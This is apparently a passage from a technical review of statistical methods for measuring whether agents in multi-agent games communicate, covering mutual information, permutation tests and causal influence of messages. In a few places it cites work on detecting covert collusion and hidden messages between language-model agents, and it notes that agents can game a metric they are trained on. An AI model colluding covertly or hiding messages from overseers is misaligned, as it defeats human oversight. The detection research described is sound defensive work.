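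The shared cause can be less obvious than the weather, such as the speaker's own movement. If a speaker in Cleanup sends A whenever it heads for the river, and the listener responds to seeing it go, then A predicts the listener's next action even if the listener ignores all symbols. This explanation could apply to the results of Jaques and colleagues, because their influence-trained agents also had higher SC, meaning that their symbols tracked their own movements more closely.

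Shared causes probably account for some of the IC measured in Hanabi. Siu and colleagues calculated the action form of IC for the game, treating hints as actions because every move can inform the other player. IC was 0.023 for an agent that chose random legal moves and 0.163 for OBL1, an agent that plays on game information and not on its partner's behaviour. Some of OBL1's score may reflect influence, since a partner's hint adds to the game information and partners may respond to OBL1's moves. But both players also see the same stacks of played cards and share a supply of hint tokens, so their moves would be somewhat related even if neither read anything into the other's.

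### When conditioning on context works

Conditioning also corrects the score in the weather example. On sunny days the message is always A and the listener always goes to the park, so neither varies and their mutual information is zero. It is also zero on rainy days, so the average is zero. IC minus the conditional score is called interaction information, which *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) applies to sender-receiver games. It is +0.693 nats for the weather example and −0.693 for match-or-oppose. In a game with both features, the two errors could cancel, and IC would look reasonable despite containing both.

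For the repair to work, the log has to contain everything that affects the listener's action. Jaques and colleagues stress that this includes the internal memory of the listener's network as well as its current view. Their influence reward conditions on both, but they don't condition on either when they report IC. The requirement is easy to meet in Lowe and colleagues' one-round games, because the agents have no past to remember. An investigator who knows only what the speaker saw can still condition on that to remove a shared cause such as the weather. This won't help with match-or-oppose if only the listener knows which kind of round it is.

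The contexts also have to repeat. With random payoffs and two actions per agent, a context consists of eight numbers that will practically never recur. If 1,000 rounds are split into 1,000 contexts, each context's table contains a single round, and the conditional score is zero for any listener. If each context has only a few rounds, chance matches inflate the score. An investigator can instead group the payoffs into four contexts by what the listener should do: match, oppose, always go to the opera, or always go to the fight. But this grouping is a guess about what the listener takes into account, and any shared cause that varies within a group will still raise the score.

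For agents built on large language models, the context may be pages of text that rarely recur, so grouping by context is impractical. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead compared paired runs on the same task, one in which the receiver had only its local view and one in which it also had a message. With one pair of models, the message raised accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775 on a test of finding relevant code and lowered it from 0.889 to 0.653 on a test of using software tools.

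The remaining requirement is that the message vary within a context, and a longer log doesn't help if it never does. Compare the listener that follows the weather with one that ignores the weather and follows the message. As long as the speaker reports accurately, both go to the park after A on sunny days and to the cinema after B on rainy ones. Their logs are identical, and so are their scores. If the speaker gets the weather wrong at random in 10% of rounds, the scores separate:

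| Listener | IC (nats) | Given the context (nats) | Does the message change its action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-or-oppose | 0 | 0.693 | Yes |
| Follows the weather, accurate speaker | 0.693 | 0 | No |
| Follows the message, accurate speaker | 0.693 | 0 | Yes |
| Follows the weather, speaker wrong in 10% | 0.368 | 0 | No |
| Follows the message, speaker wrong in 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | Yes |

The listener in the last row obeys every message, and its score of 0.325 is the highest possible there, because only 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the message remain once the weather is known. A conditional score is therefore easier to interpret next to the entropy of the message given the context. If that entropy is close to zero, a score of zero isn't evidence that the listener ignores the message.

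An investigator with access to the listener's network can compute the probabilities it assigns to its actions for any message, including one the speaker would never send in that situation, so there is no need to wait for the speaker to make mistakes. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) uses these probabilities to calculate the mutual information between message and action given what the listener sees. Giving the network message B on a sunny day would immediately distinguish the two listeners.

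## Telling a real score from chance

The formulas so far treat the frequencies in a log as if they were the true probabilities. But a log is only a sample, so even a speaker that picks its symbols at random will seem to reveal a little about its actions.

### Why random messages score above zero

Suppose a speaker in the opera-or-fight game tosses one coin to choose between messages A and B and another to choose where to go. Over 100 rounds, each combination should occur about 25 times, but the actual counts might be 28, 22, 22 and 28, which give a mutual information of 0.007 nats. Counts of 22, 28, 28 and 22 deviate in the opposite direction but also give 0.007. Because mutual information is never negative, these chance deviations can't cancel out, and the average over many such logs is above zero.

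With r symbols, s actions and n independent rounds, the expected excess is about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives this from the error in estimated entropies. A sample usually looks more uneven than the distribution it came from, so an entropy calculated from counts comes out too low. For a variable with K possible values the shortfall is about (K − 1)/2n, for which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a proof. Mutual information is the entropy of the message plus the entropy of the action, minus the entropy of the two together. The combination has rs possible values, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and subtracting it pushes the result up:

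(rs − 1)/2n − (r − 1)/2n − (s − 1)/2n = (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n.

With two symbols, two actions and 100 rounds, the excess is 0.005 nats, a small part of the 0.193 nats in the earlier table. Scoring each context separately multiplies the excess by the number of contexts, so four contexts would raise it to 0.02 nats.

### A check against random speakers

Lowe and colleagues calculated speaker consistency (SC) for agents that sent random messages, using 1,000 test games for each of 10 training runs. Their results allow a check on the formula:

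| Payoff table | Symbols | Actions | Predicted (nats) | Reported (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 2 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 4×4 | 6 | 4 | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| 8×8 | 10 | 8 | 0.0315 | 0.016 |

The first two predictions match the reported values to within rounding, but the third is twice the reported value. Assuming 2,000 test games would halve the third prediction, but it would also halve the prediction for the 4×4 game. A different number of test games therefore can't explain the discrepancy unless it applied only to the largest game.

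A possible explanation is that some combinations of symbol and action never occurred. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) states the formula for data in which every combination appears. The random messages used all ten symbols about equally (their entropy was 2.298 nats, and the maximum is 2.303), so any missing combinations would have to come from the actions. If agents used only four or five of their eight actions, the expected score would be 0.0135 or 0.018 nats, on either side of the reported 0.016. Lowe and colleagues don't comment on the figure, so this explanation is a guess. Whether it is right makes little difference to their results, because the trained agents scored between 0.187 and 0.541 nats.

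Chance matters much more when the true relationship is weak. In Bâ's example of an insurance portfolio with three age classes and four classes of claim, age carries only 0.0097 nats about the claim. A sample of 100 drivers would overstate this by 0.03 nats on average, about three times the true value. Bâ recommends subtracting this expected excess for samples of up to 200 and considers the correction unnecessary from 500. Those cut-offs suit a table with 12 cells, but ten symbols and eight actions make 80 cells, and an investigator would then need more than 5,000 rounds to reduce the excess to its level in Bâ's example at 500 drivers.

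The correction also breaks down when the data are too sparse. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of information in the layers of neural networks, the correction averaged 3.7 bits in the sparsely sampled cases, and some corrected values fell as low as −3.2 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so this failure was obvious, but other corrections in the same study failed without such a clear sign.

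### A permutation test

The expected excess is an average, so an investigator also needs to know how far a random speaker's score might exceed it. If messages and actions are independent, 2n times the estimated mutual information roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. With two symbols and two actions, this quantity exceeds 3.84 in 5% of logs. Over 100 rounds, that threshold corresponds to 0.019 nats, so chance could plausibly explain the coin-tossing speaker's 0.007 nats but is unlikely to explain the 0.193 nats in the earlier table.

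Correcting an estimate for its excess helps measure how much information there is, but makes no difference to the chi-square test. The test's threshold already includes the excess, and Bâ shows that correcting both the score and the threshold leaves every decision the same. Bâ also warns that uncorrected estimates produce too many false positives, which is true if the investigator compares them with zero.

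The chi-square approximation needs well-filled tables. A permutation test avoids this by building its comparison from the log itself:

1. Calculate the score from the log as it stands.
2. Leave the actions where they are and shuffle the messages, so that each action sits beside a message from an arbitrary round.
3. Calculate the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
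5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

If 4 of the 999 shuffled scores reach the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005, so an arbitrary pairing of these messages with these actions would rarely score so high.

The test needs no bias correction. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the upward shift is the same for the real score and the shuffled ones, provided they fill the same cells of the table, so it cancels. The average shuffled score also estimates the speaker's chance level well, because shuffling preserves how often the speaker uses each symbol, unlike the random messages of Lowe and colleagues. If a speaker uses only three of its ten symbols and there are eight actions, its chance level at 1,000 rounds is about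 0.007 nats. A baseline that used all ten symbols would put it at 0.0315 nats.

### Shuffling whole runs

Shuffling individual rounds is valid only if the rounds are independent. In repeated games they usually aren't, because agents remember earlier rounds and tend to repeat their actions.

In an experiment with 20 runs of ten rounds each, the speaker might pick A or B at random at the start of each run and repeat it for all ten rounds, while the listener ignores the speaker, picks the opera or the fight at random, and goes there every round. The log has 200 rounds but only 20 independent pairings of a symbol with a place, so the expected score is about 1/40 = 0.025 nats, ten times what the formula gives for 200 independent rounds. Shuffling single rounds breaks up the repetition, so the shuffled scores average about 0.0025 nats and only one in twenty exceeds 0.0096. The real log's score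 would exceed that threshold roughly half the time, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the listener was probably responding to the speaker.

The solution is to keep each run's messages in order and pair the whole sequence with another run's actions. The shuffled logs then contain as much repetition as the real one, and each message is still matched with an action from the same point in a run. If agents in every run change both their messages and actions as the end approaches, that shared trend raises the shuffled scores too, so it doesn't count as evidence of listening.

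The number of runs limits how small a p-value this kind of test can give. Four runs can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't go below 1/24, or about 0.042, however many rounds each run contains.

### Numbers exchanged by language models

*When Numbers Start Talking* applies a test of this kind to agents built on four large language models. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other two-player games. In each round, each agent sent a sequence of ten numbers and then chose whether to cooperate. Prompts gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and pairs were both cooperative, both selfish or mixed. In one condition, agents were told to send the other agent a message. In a second, they were told to output random numbers, and in a third, a random number generator supplied the sequences. Each combination of pairing and message type had 50 runs of each one-shot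 game and 20 runs of each ten-round game.

To obtain a table small enough to analyse, the researchers reduced each message to its most frequent number. They kept the five most common of these as separate categories and pooled the rest into a sixth. They then calculated the mutual information between the category an agent received and its decision, and compared it with 300 shuffles of whole message sequences across runs. They did this separately for every combination of model, game, pairing and number format (decimal or hexadecimal), leaving out those where the decision never varied or where there were fewer than 60 pairs of message and decision. This is how many combinations were significant at the 5% level:

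| Source of the numbers | One-shot games | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Model, told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Model, told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone should produce about three significant results in each cell. Numbers from the generator produced that many or fewer, and numbers written by models produced far more, so multiple testing can't explain the difference. The binning might have explained it, because the generator rarely repeated a number and nearly all its messages fell into the pooled category. The researchers repeated the one-shot test with messages sorted into four equal groups by their average value. In that test, 28 of 117 combinations were significant for numbers written by models and 3 of 53 for generated ones.

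It is less clear that the decisions depended on the messages. *When Numbers Start Talking* argues that they must have in one-shot games, because the agents share no history and their personalities are fixed within each combination. But the two agents in a mixed pair have different personalities, and the test pools their decisions. In the most common exchange in the Snowdrift game, the cooperative GPT-4o agent sent ten 3s and cooperated, while the selfish one sent ten 5s and defected. In the pooled table, receiving 5s therefore goes with cooperating and receiving 3s goes with defecting. This pattern would appear even if neither agent had read the other's messages.

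The shuffling procedure, as described, mixes the messages received by both agents, so it would break up this pattern and make it look significant. The random number generator can't reveal the problem because its numbers don't depend on personality. The published counts don't separate mixed pairs from the others, so it is unknown how many of the 44 significant one-shot results arose this way. Shuffling the messages received by the first agent separately from those received by the second would rule out this explanation.

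Another shared cause would remain. The second agent sees the first agent's message before writing its numbers, so that message could influence both the second agent's reply and the first agent's decision.

### Information and lift in a simulated arena

A score well above chance can still be hard to compare with another score. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained an aerial observer and a ground vehicle in a physics simulation. The observer could see which of four sectors contained the goal, and at each step it sent one of four codes to the vehicle, which had to drive to the goal. To find out what the codes stood for, they compared them with six candidate meanings, using 48 episodes from each of 25 training runs with different random seeds.

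They calculated two scores for each candidate. The first was the mutual information between the code and the candidate, divided by the smaller of their entropies. The second was lift, the accuracy of guessing the candidate's value from the code minus the accuracy of always guessing the candidate's most common value.

| Candidate meaning | Normalised information | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Goal sector | 0.232 | 0.176 |
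| Direction in which to steer | 0.298 | 0.167 |
| Whether to turn left or right | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Distance | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Elapsed time | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Already aligned | 0.218 | 0.003 |

Whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way scored almost the same as the goal sector on normalised information. But it had the lowest lift of any candidate, and was the only one whose lift was not statistically significant. Chauhan and Bera based their conclusions on lift because the denominator of the normalised score changes between candidates, so its values aren't comparable.

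An invented example shows how the normalised score and the lift can differ. Suppose the vehicle is aligned in 10 steps out of 100. The observer sends A in 20 steps, including 9 of those 10, and other codes in the remaining 80. Alignment has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, and the code removes 0.134 nats of it, so the normalised score is 0.41. But "not aligned" is the better guess after every code, including A (11 steps against 9), so the lift is zero.

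The code in this example does carry information about whether the vehicle is aligned, since A raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 45%. Chauhan and Bera therefore overstate their result when they say that the learned code carries no such information. A lift near zero shows only that the code seldom changes the best guess. Lift can also be above zero by chance. If an investigator chooses the best guess for each code and measures its accuracy on the same steps, that accuracy can't be lower than that of always guessing the majority, so small positive values such as the 0.011 for elapsed time are partly to be expected. Shuffling the codes between episodes would give a fair baseline for both scores.

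The same study shows why such comparisons are necessary. Success fell from 0.980 when agents were paired with their own partners to 0.144 when they were paired with agents from different training runs. Relabelling the codes to match the two protocols recovered 17% of the loss, but a shuffled control, which should have destroyed any real match, still recovered 9%.

### Choices that move the score

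Most other decisions in the analysis also change the score or its chance level. Finer bins can reveal distinctions that coarser ones merge, but they raise the chance level. For a speaker with four codes, sorting distances into 20 bins instead of 4 makes the expected excess more than six times as large. In the language-model study, the number of significant one-shot combinations fell from 44 to 28 when the researchers summarised the same messages by their average value.

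Reporting only the best of several time lags also inflates the result, as does reporting the highest instantaneous coordination (IC) over all pairs of agents, as Jaques and colleagues did. With two symbols, two actions and 100 rounds, a single pair of unrelated agents scores 0.005 nats on average. Among 20 such pairs, the highest score is typically about 0.022, and there is a 64% chance that at least one pair is significant at the 5% level (treating the pairs as independent). A permutation test can correct for this if it also takes the maximum over all pairs, or all lags, in every shuffle.

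Testing several candidate meanings multiplies the number of tests in the same way. Six candidates at ten lags make 60 tests, of which three should be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Chauhan and Bera used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that fails. For 60 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which takes at least 1,200 shuffles. The 300 shuffles in *When Numbers Start Talking* can't produce a p-value below 0.0033. They are enough to compare the number of significant results between conditions, as the study did, but not to single out a particular model and game.

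Each training run needs its own table, just as each payoff table does, because each pair of agents develops its own code. In the simulated arena, a lookup from code to sector was right 53.5% of the time within its own training run but only 27.1% of the time in other runs. Always guessing the most common sector in those other runs would have been right 44.5% of the time. The investigator should score each run separately and then average the scores.

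The number of training runs often limits the evidence more than the number of rounds does. Lowe and colleagues' average of 0.541 nats in the largest game has a standard error of 0.055 over ten seeds, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Testing the same agents for longer would hardly reduce that 0.055 standard error. A few seeds can also mislead about what training produces. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, five seeds seemed to show that agents either relied heavily on a public signal or nearly ignored it. With 100 seeds, 66 had more than 0.6 bits of mutual information between observation and action, 16 had less than 0.3, and the other 18 fell in between.

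## Changing the message to see whether the listener changes

Even a score far above chance shows only that messages and actions are correlated. To test whether the message affects the listener's action, an investigator who can run the listener's network can replay a step with a different message.

### Replaying one step

The investigator picks a step from a logged game and restores the listener's exact observation, memory and received message. The listener's network then outputs a probability for every action. The investigator replaces the message, keeps the other inputs the same and reads the probabilities again. The game does not need to continue from that step.

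The listener's memory must also be held fixed, as when conditioning on a log. In the agents that Jaques and colleagues studied, this memory is kept in an LSTM, a network layer with an internal state. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) sets the same condition for studies of conversations with AI systems. Varying a message while holding the history fixed isolates the message's effect, whereas comparing the same message across different histories mixes that effect with the effects of the histories.

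In the opera-or-fight game, when agent 1 speaks first, agent 2 sends a symbol back before acting, and both symbols are inputs to its action. An experimenter who changes agent 1's symbol must therefore also decide whether to keep agent 2's reply fixed or let agent 2 reply again. Keeping the reply fixed isolates the direct effect of agent 1's symbol, while letting agent 2 reply again adds any effect that passes through its reply. Either choice is reasonable, but the two can give different scores.

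### The influence formula

Write m for the message the speaker sent, b for the listener's action and z for everything held fixed. Jaques and colleagues define the influence of the message as

c = D_KL[ p(b | m, z) ‖ p(b | z) ], where p(b | z) = Σ_m′ p(b | m′, z) p(m′ | z).

The second distribution is the listener's behaviour averaged over all the messages m′ the speaker might have sent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far distribution p is from distribution q, and is zero when the two are identical. With several listeners, Jaques and colleagues add up the divergences.

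Suppose in one situation the listener goes to the opera with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, and the speaker is equally likely to send either. The average probability of the opera is then 0.6. The influence of sending A is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats, and the influence of sending B is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.184 nats.

The average of the two, 0.205 nats, is the mutual information between message and action in that situation. In general,

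I(m; b | z) = Σ_m p(m | z) D_KL[ p(b | m, z) ‖ p(b | z) ].

The 100-round log used earlier to illustrate instantaneous coordination (IC) had the same proportions and also gave 0.205 nats. But in the log, the rounds with A might have differed from the rounds with B in some way other than the message, whereas the replay changes only the message.

Jaques and colleagues used the influence of the single message rather than the average as their training reward, because it credits the particular symbol that had the effect. They also tried other measures of the distance between distributions and found that the choice of measure made little difference.

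Mutual information in nats is hard to picture, but it can be converted into a limit on how much the message changes the listener's action probabilities. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, shows that if the mutual information is I, the average shift is at most √(I/2), where the shift is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example, the limit is √(0.205/2) = 0.32, and the actual shift is 0.3 after either symbol.

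### Algorithm 1, line by line

Lowe and colleagues developed a closely related measure at the same time and adopted the name causal influence of communication (CIC) from Jaques and colleagues. Their Algorithm 1 calculates a one-step version, which covers the effect of one symbol on the listener's next action:

1. Take the listener's policy, the speaker's policy, the list of possible messages and a number of test games T. Set CIC to zero.
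2. Start a new game and generate what each agent observes.
3. For each message m, read from the speaker's network the probability p(m) of sending it, given what the speaker observes.
4. Feed m to the listener's network together with the listener's observation, and read off p(b | m) for every action b.
5. Multiply the two to get p(b, m) = p(b | m) p(m).
6. Add up p(b, m) over all messages to get p(b).
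7. For each message, add (1/T) Σ_b p(b, m) ln [ p(b, m) / (p(b) p(m)) ] to CIC.
8. Go back to line 2 until all T games are done.

The published version puts lines 3 to 7 inside a single loop over messages. A working program has to finish lines 3 to 5 for every message before running line 6, because p(b) depends on all the messages.

Line 7 contains the same formula as IC, but IC pools the games and calculates one mutual information from the pooled frequencies, while CIC calculates the mutual information within each game and then averages. If a listener responds to A in opposite ways under different payoffs, those responses therefore no longer cancel out.

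To rescore the two listeners that IC misjudged, the investigator tries messages A and B with equal weight, so p(m) is 0.5 for each, whatever the speaker would have sent.

The match-or-oppose listener uses every message but has an IC of zero. When the payoffs call for matching, it goes to the opera after A and to the fight after B. Averaged over the two messages, its probability of going to each place is 0.5, so each message has an influence of 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats. When the payoffs call for the opposite, it swaps the two actions and the influence is the same. CIC is therefore 0.693 nats, the maximum.

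The listener that watches the weather and ignores the message has an IC of 0.693, but it goes to the park on a sunny day whether the investigator sends it A or B. Its action is just as fixed on rainy days, so every logarithm in line 7 is ln 1 = 0 and its CIC is zero. The listener that obeys an accurate speaker produces an identical record, but it goes to the cinema when the investigator sends it B on a sunny day, and its CIC is 0.693.

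### Which messages to try, and how much each should count

These correct results depend on the equal weights. With the weights in line 3, an accurate speaker sends A on a sunny day with probability 1, so B has a weight of zero. The averaged behaviour then equals the behaviour after A, and CIC is 0 even though the listener obeys completely.

Algorithm 1 in effect calculates the conditional mutual information between message and action given what both agents observe, using exact probabilities from the networks instead of counts from a log. Situations therefore no longer have to recur, but the message still has to vary within a situation.

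The score can therefore fall as communication improves. If a listener always follows the message and the speaker chooses between two symbols, CIC falls from 0.693 to 0.325, 0.056 and 0 as the speaker's probability of sending the right symbol rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Someone who tracked CIC during training might conclude that the listener was responding less to messages, when in fact the speaker was becoming more reliable. With these weights, CIC isn't necessary for positive listening, although Lowe and colleagues list it as both sufficient and necessary.

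The influence formula of Jaques and colleagues, at least in the paper's main text, weights each message by its probability given what the listener observes rather than what the speaker observes. If only the speaker can see the weather, A and B are equally likely given what the listener observes, so the obedient listener scores 0.693, whereas Algorithm 1 would still give it zero. If both agents can see the weather, both versions give zero.

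A third option is to weight each message by how often the speaker uses it over all situations. The table compares this with the weights of Algorithm 1 and with equal weights:

| Listener | Weights from the speaker's policy in that situation | Weights from the speaker's overall use | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weather, accurate speaker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the message, accurate speaker | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
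| Follows the message, speaker wrong in 10% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Match-or-oppose, speaker decides by a coin toss as it speaks | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Match-or-oppose, speaker's observation settles what it says | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Responds only to a symbol the speaker never sends | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |

In the last row, the speaker uses only A and B out of four available symbols. The listener goes to the fight after C and to the opera after any other symbol. With equal weights on all four symbols, the listener scores 0.562 nats, although its action is the same for every message it receives. Equal weights measure what the listener could respond to, including symbols it never received in training. A neural network will produce some output for such a symbol, but nothing in training shaped that output.

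Weighting symbols by overall use excludes those the speaker never sends, and seems the best default for testing whether a listener responds to its partner's vocabulary. It still allows unfamiliar combinations of symbol and weather. For example, B is an ordinary symbol, but a listener with an accurate partner has never received it on a sunny day, so its response may be an accident of training. With an accurate speaker, the test has to use such combinations, because only they can distinguish a listener that follows the weather from one that follows the message.

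The score with Algorithm 1's weights is therefore worth reporting too. If it is well above zero, the listener responds to differences that occur in ordinary play. If only the overall-use score is above zero, the evidence comes entirely from combinations that the speaker would not have produced. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes its result conditional on a check of common support, which in this setting means that the replacement messages also occur in comparable situations. Its game avoids much of the problem because the receiver has to act on the message alone, so the message can't contradict anything else the receiver saw.

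With messages in ordinary language, a replacement can also fail to fit the conversation. Denamganaï first planned to swap in a message from another round but dropped the idea because such a message may refer to prices and events that the listener has no information about. A single replacement is also unreliable because it may imply the same thing as the original, in which case even a listener that uses the messages won't change its action. Denamganaï instead averaged over several messages drawn from the speaker's own policy at the same point in the game. This worked because a script chose the speaker's messages partly at random. A speaker that always sends the same message in a given situation would have supplied no alternatives.

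An investigator can sometimes get a natural replacement message by changing what the sender sees and letting it write a new one. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents on 1,000 pairs of examples in which the receiver's input stays the same and only a fact known to the sender changes. If the receiver's answer changes accordingly, the information can only have come through the channel. The study also swaps real messages while keeping the receiver's input fixed, which separates the effect of the particular message from the effect of having a channel at all. Further checks use blank messages, random messages with matching statistics, and the receiver's own message fed back to it.

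Another kind of replacement is to reword a message while keeping its meaning. Denamganaï uses this to look for private understandings between agents, comparing how much the rewording changes the intended partner's actions with how much it changes those of an uninvolved stand-in.

### Zeroing, scrambling, retraining and reading the weights

Many researchers use simpler tests than CIC. The simplest is to replace all messages with zeros after training and see whether the reward falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this test, because neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on and may fail even if the messages contained nothing useful.

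For example, a speaker might send A in every round of training. The listener's input for A is then always 1, and its network may learn to rely on that 1 as though it were a fixed part of the network. Setting that input to zero could change the listener's action and sharply reduce its reward, even though A never carried any information. (Lowe and colleagues' formal definition of positive listening also compares a message with a blank one, so it has the same problem.) If zeroing the messages doesn't lower the reward, the agents probably didn't need them in the games tested.

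Scrambling after training replaces each message with one from a random round. The listener still receives only familiar symbols, each about as often as before. If a speaker always sends A, scrambling changes nothing and causes no false alarm. A fall in reward is therefore better evidence that the agents relied on the content of the messages, though some combinations of message and situation will still be new to the listener. The test can also miss listening when an agent's responses to messages help half the time and hurt half the time. Scrambling may then leave its average reward unchanged, while its CIC stays high.

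Scrambling messages throughout training tests whether a speaker's messages become linked to its actions even when they can't help its partner. Lowe and colleagues replaced every message the agents sent with a random symbol, starting with the first training game. The speaker couldn't learn to inform its partner by being rewarded for it, so any link between its messages and its actions must have had another cause. If the link is as strong as in ordinary training, the messages' usefulness isn't needed to explain it there either.

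Lowe and colleagues prefer training new agents without a channel to removing the channel from trained agents, because it avoids unfamiliar inputs. But besides the concern about extra network capacity, this method compares two sets of agents, so it doesn't show which messages a particular listener responds to, or whether it responds in a given situation.

Finally, the investigator can inspect the listener's weights. The message input norm is the overall size of the weights that the first layer of the listener's network applies to the message inputs. If it is exactly zero, no message can affect anything the listener does. This is the only one of these tests that can rule out listening in every situation, including untested ones.

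A norm above zero is weak evidence that the message weights affect the listener's actions. If symbol A raises two units in the first layer by the same amount and the next layer subtracts one from the other, A has no effect on the action, even if its weights are large. The weights might also be the same for every symbol, so that the listener can detect a message but not which one. Networks also start with random weights, so the norm will rarely reach exactly zero even if training doesn't reward using the channel. Lowe and colleagues found message weights about as large as the payoff weights in their agents.

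### Delayed effects and long messages

One-step CIC can miss a message's delayed effects. In Cleanup, for example, a symbol may lead a listener to start cleaning the river ten steps later without changing its next action. To detect this effect, the investigator has to restore the whole game to the moment of the message, replace the message, and let the game run on. The result also includes indirect effects, such as the speaker changing its later messages because the listener moved differently.

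Longer messages take more computation to test. With ten symbols and messages of five symbols, there are 100,000 possible messages to try at each step. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a small set of messages from the speaker's policy and following the behaviour of nearby agents for a limited number of steps, but they didn't test this. Sampling from the speaker's policy would also bring back the problem of the speaker that always sends the same message.

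Agents sample their actions, so two runs continued from the same point will diverge even with the same message. The investigator needs repeated runs with the original message to measure this difference. Denamganaï, who had to estimate action probabilities from a few sampled replies, subtracted the average distance between two sets of replies to the same message. Denamganaï also avoided the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it becomes infinite if an action appears in one small sample but not the other.

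In Treasure Hunt, the finder reports on tunnels that only the collector can reach. Eccles and colleagues let each episode run for 100 steps, then replaced every message from the finder with the symbol most strongly linked to a particular tunnel. They measured how long the collector took to get close to the treasure's position at the bottom of that tunnel. In a typical run, the average over 100 episodes fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1. In the run with the highest reward, it fell from 85.4 to 41.3.

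This is good evidence that the override changed where the collector went. However, the published comparison is with an untouched channel, where the symbol varies, so part of the effect might come from receiving any steady signal. A second override, using a constant symbol linked to a different tunnel, would make the evidence stronger.

### When the measure becomes a training aim

Eccles and colleagues also adapted CIC to cover all the messages a listener has received so far. Let x_t be the listener's history up to step t and x′_t the same history without the messages. Their score is approximately

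D_KL[ π(b | x_t) ‖ π̄(b | x′_t) ],

where π is the listener's policy and π̄ is what it does on average when the messages are unknown. To get π̄, they run the listener's network with zeros in place of the messages, and train its output to match its usual behaviour as closely as the rest of the history allows. Zeros are then a familiar input that stands for a missing message, which avoids the main objection to zeroing.

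However, π̄ is an average over the messages that normally accompany a given history. If the listener could have predicted the message from what it saw, such as an accurate report of weather it can see, the score is again zero, even if the listener obeys the message.

Eccles and colleagues wanted the score mainly for training. Without help, agents often get stuck in the babbling equilibrium described earlier. Their signalling bias, described earlier, pushes the speaker to vary its messages with its history. Their listening bias rewards the listener for the size of the gap between π and π̄, measured as the sum of absolute differences because this made training more stable. They trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition:

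| Added to training | Digit sums: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

A run counted as successful if its reward was above a threshold. In Treasure Hunt the threshold was 13, the highest final reward in 50 runs without communication.

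The digit-sum results also suggest why the biases work. At intervals during training, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel given its partner's current behaviour. With the listening bias, the speaker's possible gain rose before the listener's, because the speaker's messages now had some effect. With the signalling bias, the listener's possible gain rose first and the speaker's followed.

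Rewarding the speaker for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done, produced no successful runs with digit sums and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues explain the digit-sum failure by noting that the most influential symbol for a given listener does not depend on the digit the speaker sees, so the speaker can send that symbol every time. Reviewers had asked for this comparison, according to the paper's published NeurIPS 2019 reviews. One reviewer also thought that the agents trained without a bias had too little help to be a fair baseline, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

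Training on CIC makes it weaker evidence of communication, just as training on the trajectory score weakens that score. A listener could satisfy the listening bias and get a high CIC by turning left after A and right after B, regardless of where the treasure is or why the speaker sent the symbol. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of making actions depend on messages are harmful, particularly before the speaker has developed a useful code. They meant the biases only to get agents to start using the channel.

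The same concern applies, less strongly, to the agents of Jaques and colleagues. Their influence reward is, on average, a mutual information between message and action, so it isn't surprising that they also had high IC at influential moments. But only the speakers received that reward for their messages. The listeners weren't rewarded for responding, so their responses are somewhat better evidence than those of listeners trained with the listening bias.

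Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures because agents may exploit any one of them. For agents trained with a communication bias, the most useful measures are the ones the bias didn't reward. In Treasure Hunt, these were rewards above 13 and the collector's faster trips to the tunnel that the overridden channel indicated.

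## An experiment in which informative messages went unused

Lowe and colleagues ran their main experiment on a version of the opera-or-fight game in which the payoffs change every round. When the payoffs stayed the same, agents settled on fixed actions and had no need to talk. The changing payoffs were meant to make each agent less certain of what the other would do. The speakers then developed messages that carried information about their next actions, but the listeners made almost no use of them.

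### The game and the agents

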